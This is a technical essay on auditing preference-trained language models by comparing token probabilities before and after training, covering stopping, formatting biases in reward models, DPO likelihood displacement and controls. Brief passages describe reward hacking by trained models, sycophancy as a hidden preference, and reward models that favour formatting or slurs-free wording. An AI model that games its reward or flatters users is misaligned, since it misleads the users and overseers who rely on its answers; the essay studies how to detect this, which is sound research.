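*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) describes a way to find out, with little compute, how much of a change comes from stopping alone. The method adds a fixed number, $b$, to the stop token's logit at every step. If the model always chooses its most likely token, a single run is enough to calculate the result for every positive $b$. The run needs to record the gap at each step, which is how far the stop token's log probability is below that of the most likely other token. The response with a given $b$ is the original response, cut at the first step where the gap is no larger than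 $b$. If the gaps at four successive sentence ends are 3.0, 1.2, 2.0 and 0.4, and the gaps elsewhere are large, a $b$ of 0.5 ends the response at the fourth sentence and a $b$ of 1.5 ends it at the second.

Lee applied this to four versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, that had been preference-trained to mention fewer objects that weren't in the picture. All four did so, but they also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. For three of them, making the original model stop early enough to mention only as many real objects as the trained model reproduced 58–86% of the reduction in errors. Matching caption length reproduced only 0–22%, because the trained models' captions were still long. One trained model wrote longer captions than the original, at 93 words against 90, but named 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2.

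Making those three models stop later recovered only 2–9% of the lost objects, and 94–96% of the added mentions repeated a kind of object the caption had already named. This is a reason for caution about methods like the one in *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), which tries to get more detailed captions by training a model only to make the stop token less likely. It also shows that the stop token can explain a response's length without explaining how training changed its content.

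### Other causes of a change in stopping

The stop token's probability can change because of the training code rather than the reward model. Reinforcement learning code limits the length of responses, and a response that reaches the limit has no stop token. Because scores for unfinished responses are unreliable, Lambert recommends scoring a response only at its stop token and penalizing responses that run too long.

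The size of the penalty varies. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a fixed score of −1 for responses without a stop token, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses −10, and *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, uses −0.5. These scores belong to different reward scales, so they aren't directly comparable. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a model trained on maths gets a reward of zero when the length limit cuts off its solution, which makes such solutions less likely. Early in that training, accuracy rose mainly because fewer solutions ran into the limit. All these rules encourage stopping, even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on length.

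A penalty like this can also hide a length bias. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tried penalties from 5 to 40 points for a missing stop token and settled on 10, but PPO still tended towards longer responses. When the penalty and the bias push in opposite directions, a small change in the stop token's probability is weak evidence that the reward model is neutral about length. Plotting the change against position may help to separate the two effects. A penalty for reaching the limit should make stopping more likely mostly in long responses, whereas a bias against length should make it more likely in short ones too.

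The reinforcement learning algorithm itself can favour longer or shorter responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO, with commonly used settings, favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive, because it averages the loss over a response's tokens. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so if the code doesn't standardize the scores, adding a constant to all of them could change the length of responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the KL penalty adds up over tokens and so lowers the total reward of long responses.

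Truncation causes a similar problem in DPO code, which usually cuts very long responses to a maximum length and so removes their stop tokens. If chosen responses are longer, they lose their stop tokens more often than rejected ones do. Training then lowers the probability of the stop token at the end of rejected responses without always raising it at the end of chosen ones.

A change in the chat template, the format that marks where each turn begins and ends, can produce the largest false result. If the reference model ends its turns with one control token and the trained model uses another, the first token will seem much less likely after training and the second much more likely, even though responses stay the same length. Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that can end a response fixes this. It also helps to confirm that the software stops at each of them.

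### Formatting in reward models

Reward models often favour particular formats, but which formats they favour differs a great deal. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a feature such as bold text and removed it, which gave 200 pairs for each feature. They then measured how often each model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half:

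| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Zephyr, by implicit reward | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |

With 200 pairs, any result between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no preference. FsfairX strongly favours bold text and strongly disfavours emoji. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further to remove several biases, but it favours lists more strongly than the original does.

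The last row is especially relevant to token readouts. Zephyr was a DPO model without a separate reward model, so Zhang and colleagues scored each response by the log ratio of its probabilities under Zephyr and Zephyr's base model. A readout from the same two checkpoints should show exclamation marks becoming more likely and bold markers less likely, which anyone with both models could check.

A small amount of data is enough to create a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists in 51% of pairs and bold text in 57.5%. They then added pairs that favoured a format, which made up 0.7% of the data. Pairs that favoured lists raised the preference for lists to 77.5%, and pairs that favoured bold text raised the preference for bold to 88%.

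When the researchers used these reward models to label responses for DPO, the trained Llama model used more bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model that showed almost no preference for lists. Lists may have increased along with something else that reward model scored highly, such as detail, just as "Sure" increased along with lists in the earlier example. PPO and a version of DPO that kept generating and labelling new responses increased the use of these formats more than ordinary DPO did.

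People may also want the formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. They collected three human judgements for each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred the version with a list or similar structure in 89.5% of cases, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. When the researchers retrained the reward models to reduce this preference, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

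Disagreement was highest, at more than 50%, for technical jargon and for vague answers that make many general claims. No particular tokens mark an answer as vague, so a readout is least likely to reveal the bias toward vagueness, which is one of the biases that people shared least.

### How much stylistic tokens change anyway

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), the best-known study of token changes in chat models, can easily give the impression that preference training mostly changes style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token, and checked where each token ranked in the base model's predictions for that position. The base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining positions often contained words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", tokens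 that begin lists, and refusal wording. The differences were largest near the start of the response.

But this study compared base models with finished chat models, so its results include the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Two of the three pairs in its main comparison involved only supervised fine-tuning. In all three pairs, 5% to 7% of positions were outside the top three, and the pairs had many words in common. A chat model can therefore acquire these stylistic tokens without a reward model, which is another reason to use the reference model as the earlier checkpoint.

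Reinforcement learning may also affect a narrower range of words than supervised fine-tuning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on maths caused shifts in words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning on maths caused shifts in many more kinds of token, some irrelevant to the task.

Ranks are also too coarse to detect small changes in stopping. If the chance of ending a response falls from 0.10 to 0.08, some other token will usually be the most likely both before and after training, so Lin and colleagues' method would record no change.

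### Grouping tokens before scoring them

To test for a formatting bias, it is best to collect the tokens that serve the same purpose into a group and measure the group as a whole. These groups cover the common cases:

| Group | Tokens to include | Where to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bold markers | Double asterisks, with or without attached spaces or punctuation | Starts of lines and phrases |
| List markers | Hyphens, single asterisks, bullet characters, digits | Starts of lines |
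| Headings | Runs of hash marks | Starts of lines |
| Line breaks | Single and double breaks, including those joined to punctuation | Ends of sentences |
| Emoji | Whole emoji and the first pieces of split ones | Starts of lines, ends of sentences |
| Exclamation marks | All tokens that contain one | Ends of sentences |
| Opening phrases | "Sure", "Certainly", "Great" and similar words | First token of the response |

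A token's position matters because the same token can have different uses. A hyphen usually marks a list item at the start of a line but not in "well-known", and a digit in a maths solution is rarely a list number. Emoji need special care because many tokenizers split them into several pieces, and different emoji can share the same first piece.

The group's log ratio uses the total probability of its tokens, so that a change of marker doesn't look like a change of format. Suppose that at the start of a line, the hyphen's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the asterisk's rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The asterisk's log ratio is 1.39, which could put it near the top of a readout. But the total is 0.12 before and after, so the model starts list items just as often, with a different mix of markers.

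Grouping tokens can also reveal a change that no single token shows clearly. A vocabulary may contain a dozen tokens for line breaks, alone or joined to full stops, colons and brackets. If ten of them each rise in probability from 0.004 to 0.008, none looks important, but together they rise from 0.04 to 0.08, so the model now breaks the line twice as often at those positions.

Anyone running this test should choose the token groups before looking at the results, because among tens of thousands of tokens it is easy to find a few that became more likely and invent a category for them. Some formatting biases also involve ordinary words. One of the planted beliefs in the model that Kocher and colleagues examined is that reward models prefer two bulleted lists with the titles "compare" and "contrast". A group of list markers would include the bullets but not the titles, so the ungrouped list is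 still worth reading.

The same groups are easy to count in sampled responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks. If a group's probability rises but its count in sampled responses doesn't, the rise may be at positions that the trained model rarely reaches.

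Length and formatting often increase together, since a list of five points usually takes more text than one sentence. RM-Bench, a benchmark that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses, helps separate them because it includes concise, detailed plain-text, and detailed Markdown versions of each answer. Measuring the probability of stopping on the plain versions avoids confusing a general tendency to keep writing with a tendency to finish a list.

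Testing on selected prompts can also show whether extra length or formatting is likely to be unwelcome. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs of chatbot responses in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. If the trained model is less likely to stop and uses more list markers on those prompts too, the change probably goes against what those users wanted.

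## When an upweighted token is not a rewarded token

A token can become more likely because the reward model scores it highly, or because it tends to lead to something that scores highly. Preference training can also make tokens more likely when they have no such connection to the reward. With DPO, some of these tokens don't occur in any preference pair.

### Probability that goes to neither response

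The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Training can widen this gap while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's log probability falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls a fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement". When both responses in a pair become less likely, the probability they lose must go to other responses, since probabilities sum to one.

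The simplest case has one prompt, two responses of one token each, and a fixed unembedding matrix. Write $h$ for the final hidden state after the prompt, and $w_c$ and $w_r$ for the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens. As with any two tokens, the gap between their log probabilities is $h \cdot (w_c - w_r)$. The loss falls as this gap grows, which happens fastest when $h$ moves along $w_c - w_r$. If training could adjust $h$ directly, a small step would change it by $\varepsilon\,(w_c - w_r)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The logit of any token $v$ would then change by

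$$\Delta z_v = \varepsilon\; w_v \cdot (w_c - w_r).$$

Suppose the chosen token's row is (1, 1), the rejected token's row is (1, 0), and a bystander that appears in no pair has the row (0, 3). The difference between the chosen and rejected rows is (0, 1). A step raises the chosen token's logit by ε, leaves the rejected token's logit unchanged, and raises the bystander's by 3ε. The bystander gains three times as much as the chosen token. If the hidden state starts at (2, 0) and β is 1, training proceeds like this:

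| Hidden state | DPO loss | Chosen | Rejected | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| (2, 1) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| (2, 2) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The loss keeps falling, but the chosen token gains probability only at first. It starts to lose probability once its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average rise over all tokens. By the last row, the bystander's log ratio is 2.6 and the chosen token's is −1.4. A token readout would rank the bystander first and list the chosen token among those that fell.

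The chosen and rejected rows have the same first coordinate, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remainder may have little to do with what the chosen token means. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never", the subtraction may remove much of the negation that the two words share and leave a direction that also favours "Yes".

Displacement is weaker when training also updates the unembedding matrix, because each step then moves the chosen token's row towards the hidden state. At the start of the example, this would add 4ε to the chosen token's logit. The paper proves that in this one-token case the chosen token never loses probability if training updates only the unembedding matrix. Displacement therefore comes through the hidden state, and it may be worse in LoRA runs that freeze the output layer.

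However, training the matrix also makes a token chosen for one prompt more likely on other prompts with similar hidden states. The hidden states of the prompts the researchers checked almost always had positive dot products with each other. A word such as "Sorry", chosen in answers to dangerous requests, could therefore become more likely in answers to harmless ones.

### Displacement in real models

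The researchers tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of words. They repeated this ten times per pair with different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. These are some of the results:

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's largest drop | Notable tokens that gained |
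|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The drops are the largest between any two steps, so they don't describe the finished models. The tokens with opposite meanings also gained mostly at the beginning. After 5 steps, "Yes" had risen in all eight of the OLMo runs that the researchers kept, by an average of 0.40. By step 25 it was no longer among the three tokens that had gained most, and nearly all the gain had gone to other forms of "no". An auditor could have inferred a preference for agreement from the early checkpoint and for a particular spelling from the later one, although the pair expressed neither preference.

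In a larger experiment, the researchers sampled two responses from a chat model for each of several hundred unsafe prompts and labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on new prompts.

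No pair ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. Yet a readout on these prompts would probably show refusal words becoming less likely and compliant openings more likely, and an auditor might conclude that the judges had favoured compliance. The researchers used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, which may have exaggerated the effect. They don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

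Rafailov and colleagues had linked the falling probability of chosen responses to the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-word experiments also produced displacement in base models without that stage. Several other papers blame pairs whose two responses are too similar, although, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, they measure similarity in different ways. *Unintentional Unalignment* proposes a measure based on hidden states:

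$$\Big(\sum_k h^c_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h^r_k\Big) \;-\; \Big\|\sum_k h^c_k\Big\|^2.$$

Here $h^c_k$ and $h^r_k$ are the final hidden states from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted it poorly. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores largely avoided the loss of refusals.

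Someone with the preference pairs can check for displacement directly by computing the log ratio of each whole response. If the chosen responses have mostly negative log ratios, the next step is to find out where the probability went. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) scores reworded and reformatted versions of the chosen responses and keeps those versions out of training. If they gain probability while the originals lose it, the displacement is probably harmless.

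A few tokens can account for most of the fall, so it also helps to look at tokens individually. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Most tokens had log ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log ratio in a response was typically around −10. They suggest that tokens with very low probabilities receive outsized updates. The token that falls most may therefore be one that already had a low probability, rather than one that the judges particularly disliked.

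Reinforcement learning against a reward model offers some protection from displacement. Once a bystander becomes likely, the model being trained starts to generate it, and the reward model scores the result. If the score is low, later updates make the bystander less likely. Standard DPO lacks this correction because it never scores the model's own outputs during training.

### Implicit rewards depend on wording

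Even when DPO makes the chosen responses more likely, it may favour their words more than their meaning. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the hidden state at the end of the response. Both can be trained from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

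Their argument assumes that training leaves the hidden states fixed and updates only the last layer. In an explicit reward model, that layer is a single list of weights. A training step on one pair changes the score of any other response $y$ by

$$\Delta r(y) = \varepsilon\; h_y \cdot (h_c - h_r),$$

where each $h$ is now the hidden state after a complete response. Suppose the pair prefers "Yes" to "No". "Certainly" probably has a similar hidden state to "Yes", so its score rises too, even if it never appears in the training data.

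For an implicit reward, the last layer is the unembedding matrix, which has a separate row for each token. The same step changes the rows for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Certainly" and "Never". These two words still gain or lose probability because the softmax total changes, but their log ratios change by the same amount, so the model does not learn to prefer "Certainly" to "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that after training on one-token responses, an implicit reward does no better than chance at ranking tokens that weren't in the training pairs.

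In longer responses, training on one token affects another through the dot product of their hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ, especially if each is likely in the other's context, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

In a small test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had made the implicit rewards higher for disagreement when the wording changed.

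The effect was smaller on ordinary preference data. The researchers trained six models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on chat preferences. They then tested them on the original test responses, on versions paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on maths and code:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
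| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points and that of the implicit rewards by only 4.4. This partly conflicts with the idea that implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues reply that the original test responses also differ from the training responses mainly in wording, so the implicit rewards were already at a disadvantage there. Their view has clearer support from models trained on maths preferences, where the explicit models scored 98.8% on another set of maths problems and the implicit rewards scored 51.5%. But after chat training, the implicit rewards did better than the explicit models on maths and code, which shows that implicit rewards also learn more than surface wording.

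The main danger in a readout is concluding that judges preferred a particular word when they actually preferred its meaning. If judges favoured agreement and the chosen responses usually expressed it with "Certainly", DPO might make "Certainly" more likely and "Of course" less likely, which would look like a preference for one stock phrase. Measuring several synonyms together, as in the tests for formatting, makes this mistake less likely. Repeating the measurement in another language also helps, though a null result there could mean that DPO failed to carry the preference over.

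### The ranking changes during training

Zhao and colleagues found the 56% overlap between early and late rankings in a small run that trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on 2,000 preference examples. They tracked the log ratios at 15 checkpoints and compared which tokens were in the top fifth by absolute value. Two random fifths would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking partly predicted the later one.

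Their method, Se-DPO, takes advantage of this change by giving each token's log ratio its own weight and continually updating it, whereas ordinary DPO weights all tokens equally. A small neural network computes the weight from the size of the log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. In a separate run, the top fifth of tokens by weight at the early checkpoint had only a 33.6% overlap with the top fifth at the final checkpoint. That figure describes the learned weights, so it doesn't estimate how much a readout would change.

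Token weights from early in training helped little. With Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary DPO won 29.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses. Freezing the token weights after about the first 4% of training raised this to 30.1%, and updating them throughout raised it to 34.2%. An auditor with several saved checkpoints should therefore give more weight to tokens that stay near the top through the later ones.

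This matters particularly for formatting. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit reward gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks, and they suggest that this happens mainly early in training. So line breaks near the top of an early readout could be a temporary effect. But they can also be meaningful. Se-DPO sometimes gave them high weights in poetry, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their role in the structure.

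A late checkpoint doesn't guarantee a clear ranking either. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows an example in which DPO gave a few wrong tokens a lower reward but gave all the others nearly the same reward. In the altered summaries that Rafailov and colleagues examined, the false details stood out much more clearly. Both papers rely on selected examples, so neither shows which pattern is more common.

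### Preferences that a readout misses

Reinforcement learning can't pass on a preference for something that the language model never writes during training, so the flaws that show up depend partly on the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, points out that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. It cites experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Finding no flaws with one language model is therefore weak evidence that the same reward model is safe to use with another.

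A readout can also miss a preference that training did pass on, if no fixed set of tokens expresses it. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an important example. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus to answers that agree with the user. An auditor asks yes-or-no questions in which half the users say they believe the answer is yes and half say no. Before training, both answers have a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the answer that agrees with the user has a probability of 0.7.

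The log ratio of "Yes" is now 0.34 for users who believe yes and −0.51 for users who believe no, an average of −0.09. "No" has the same average. A count of the tokens that rose would include each word in half the contexts, which might look like a preference for direct answers. The count would not connect the words to the users' opinions.

An auditor can reveal the connection by asking each question twice, changing only the user's stated belief, and subtracting one log ratio of "Yes" from the other. The difference is 0.85 for every question. But the auditor must already suspect sycophancy to run this test, and the readout's main advantage is that it doesn't require a suspicion in advance. Random web pages wouldn't help, because most of them contain no user to agree with. Stock phrases such as "You're right" might become more likely, but that wouldn't show whether the model has become more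 polite or has started to abandon correct answers.

Kocher and colleagues mention sycophancy as one behaviour an auditor might need to find. Their lists missed most of the 52 planted beliefs, even though the training documents named the subject of each one. Sycophancy is a preference for agreement and has no specific subject like chocolate or Kotlin, so it would probably be harder to find.

### Controls for a token readout

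Someone with the preference data and training code can repeat the training with one change and compare the resulting token lists. Three versions are especially useful, including the shuffled labels described earlier:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second random seed | Tokens that rose by chance in one run | Displacement, if it happens in every run |
| Shuffled preference labels | Side effects of training on the same text | Displacement, which depends on the labels |
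| Supervised training on the chosen responses only | The idea that imitation alone explains a rise, if the token doesn't rise here | Whether a token that rises in both runs was also preferred |

It is unclear whether anyone has run these controls on a token readout from full-scale preference training, but related experiments show what to expect.

The repeated one-word runs in *Unintentional Unalignment* work much like a test with several seeds, although each run also used a different prompt. In all ten runs that trained Gemma to prefer "No" to "Never", a form of "No" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability after 5 steps. The word fragment "kshake" was among them in only one run. By step 25, "balenciaga" had reached the top three in one run with a gain of about 10⁻²², and another token had reached it despite losing a little probability. So few tokens had gained probability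 that noise filled the remaining places. A second seed would filter out these tokens, but not OLMo's early rise in "Yes", which happened in every run.

Shuffling the labels wouldn't catch that rise either. In the bystander example, swapping the chosen and rejected tokens reverses the direction the hidden state moves. Swapping half the labels makes the two directions largely cancel, so the bystander hardly changes. An auditor who saw it rise only with the real labels might conclude that the judges preferred it.

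The closest published experiments use reinforcement learning with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines a random reward as a coin flip that doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. According to *Checking the Checkers*, such rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one maths test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

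Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that the training algorithm amplifies Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. If so, a readout could show code tokens becoming more likely even though the reward could not have favoured them. Others propose that the model had already been trained on the test problems, or that random rewards harm stronger models less. Whatever the cause, training without useful labels can change a model considerably, so an auditor shouldn't expect a shuffled run to leave token probabilities unchanged.

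A single shuffled run may also be unrepresentative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained one OLMo 2 checkpoint 32 times with random rewards, on prompts that combined a maths instruction with random tokens. Accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 20.5%, and the best run finished at 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The starting checkpoint made a large difference too. The researchers trained two checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points in accuracy and the earlier one gained 2.9. These experiments didn't measure token probabilities, but they are a good reason to run the shuffled control several times, always from the same reference model.

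Supervised training on the chosen responses is the most useful of the three controls for detecting displacement. In the bystander example, continued DPO pushes the bystander's probability towards one. Supervised training on the chosen token might briefly raise that probability but would eventually push it towards zero. A token that rises only under DPO and hardly ever occurs in the chosen responses is therefore probably a bystander.

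The result is harder to interpret if both kinds of training make the token more likely. Hyphens might become more likely under supervised training because the chosen responses contain lists. The judges may have preferred those lists, or the rejected responses may have contained just as many. Supervised training can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the rejected responses.

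## Checking a suspected bias against the reward model or the preference data

An auditor can use a token readout to list suspected biases. If hyphens have become more likely, the reward model may favour lists, or the increase may have another cause. Anyone who has the reward model can test this directly by scoring responses with and without the hyphens. DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model, so the next best check is to examine the preference pairs.

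### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A reward model can also produce a ranked list of tokens. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

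Rashid and colleagues proved that scores for unfinished responses can be meaningless. That problem doesn't arise here, because a single word is a complete answer to this question. Scoring 256,000 answers in this search with a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 17 minutes, assuming a prompt of about 30 tokens and the same GPU as earlier.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" first, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suggest that these words occur disproportionately in the rejected responses of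 the training data.

In a broader test of agreement, the reward models scored more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that internet users had also ranked. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. The 0.29 is hard to interpret because the users weren't a representative sample. The 0.55 is a good reason not to assume that a bias in one reward model also exists in another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

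The reward models also tended to favour common words. In all ten models, more frequent words scored higher as answers to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" This was also true in eight models when the question said "greatest" and in seven when it said "worst". Positive words are more frequent in English, which could explain part of this, so the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. The link then held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A common word in a readout may therefore reflect something the reward model favours, although we can't tell from one-word answers whether it also favours words like "and" in the middle of a sentence.

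Some tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both the "best" and "worst" versions of the question, and many scored badly on both, so changing the word didn't simply reverse the ranking. Anyone testing a suspected word should therefore try it with several prompts, including some where it would be a poor answer.

### What the language models' own probabilities showed

The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of ranking tokens by a fine-tuned language model's own probabilities. They report that common tokens such as "The" and "A" dominated the results, though they add that other prompts might have worked better. Their appendix gives the rankings for five Gemma base models and the instruction-tuned version of each:

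| Model | Top three, base | Top three, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | "The", "I", "That" | "The", bold marker, "Love" |
| Gemma 7B | "The", "It", "I" | "Love", "Truth", "Happiness" |
| Gemma 2 2B | "The", "A", "I" | "Love", bold marker, "Life" |
| Gemma 2 9B | "The", "I", "What" | "Love", "Life", bold marker |
| Gemma 2 27B | "Love", "The", "I" | "Love", bold marker, "As" |

"The" ranks first for four of the five base models, while "Love" ranks first for four of the five instruction-tuned ones, so common tokens are mostly a problem with the base models. Comparing the two columns would largely remove this problem, because "The" was already likely before training. The comparison would probably pick out "Love" and the bold marker instead. The table gives only ranks, which aren't enough to calculate log ratios. The instruction-tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning,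 and the researchers formatted the question differently for the two kinds of model.

A bold marker is a plausible start to an answer but a poor answer by itself, so scoring single tokens is a bad way to test whether a reward model favours it. For longer answers, the researchers ran a search on the smallest Gemma reward model. The search starts from placeholder tokens and repeatedly replaces one token with another that should change the score in the desired direction. For the "greatest thing" question, one of the best results was a bold marker followed by "LIFE.", which scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE", the best single token.

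Bold markers and emoji appeared in many of the high-scoring strings. But most of the longer strings were ungrammatical, and a language model under a KL penalty would almost never write them. So the search can find text that a reward model overvalues, but it doesn't show that training would produce that text. The score of 9.4 for "LIFE." with a bold marker also doesn't show how much the marker contributed, because that requires scoring "LIFE." without it.

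### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A reward model can have biases that didn't come from its preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used a psychology dictionary that classifies words as concerning agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success"), or communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family").

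Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built on Gemma did. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma reward model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama reward model. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

The researchers found the same difference in the next-token probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models, including versions with no instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. In a run on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the run and then stayed roughly constant. They estimate that closing it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. That may not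 be enough in other cases, since two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed clearly. The method used to train those two may preserve more of the original language model.

A reward model might reward the word "freedom" even if the judges who labelled its training pairs were indifferent to it. Finding no preference for a word in the preference data is therefore weak evidence that the reward model doesn't reward it.

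Christian and colleagues also tested which way of scoring tokens best recovers a known change. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions like these with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared the model's probabilities before and after. Only four of eight possible scores put all ten words at the top, and the plain log ratio, which favours rare tokens, was not among them.

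One of the successful scores was the log ratio multiplied by the token's probability after training, the weighted score described earlier. The researchers prefer to multiply by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{before}} + p_{\text{after}}}{2}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The choice of weighting matters for tokens that become less likely. If training lowers a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.01, weighting by the later probability gives −0.03, which is easy to overlook, while weighting by the average of the earlier and later probabilities gives −0.53. The test was easy because the model saw the same ten answers repeatedly in supervised training.

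### Matched pairs

The most direct test of a suspected bias is to score matched pairs, two versions of the same response that differ only in the relevant feature. To test for a preference for lists, an auditor could take 200 answers and write each as both prose and bullets, with the same sentences in the same order. The average difference in score measures the strength of the preference, and the share of pairs in which the list scores higher shows how consistent it is.

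Suppose the lists score 0.5 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.07, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means the reward model predicts a 62% chance that a judge would choose the list.

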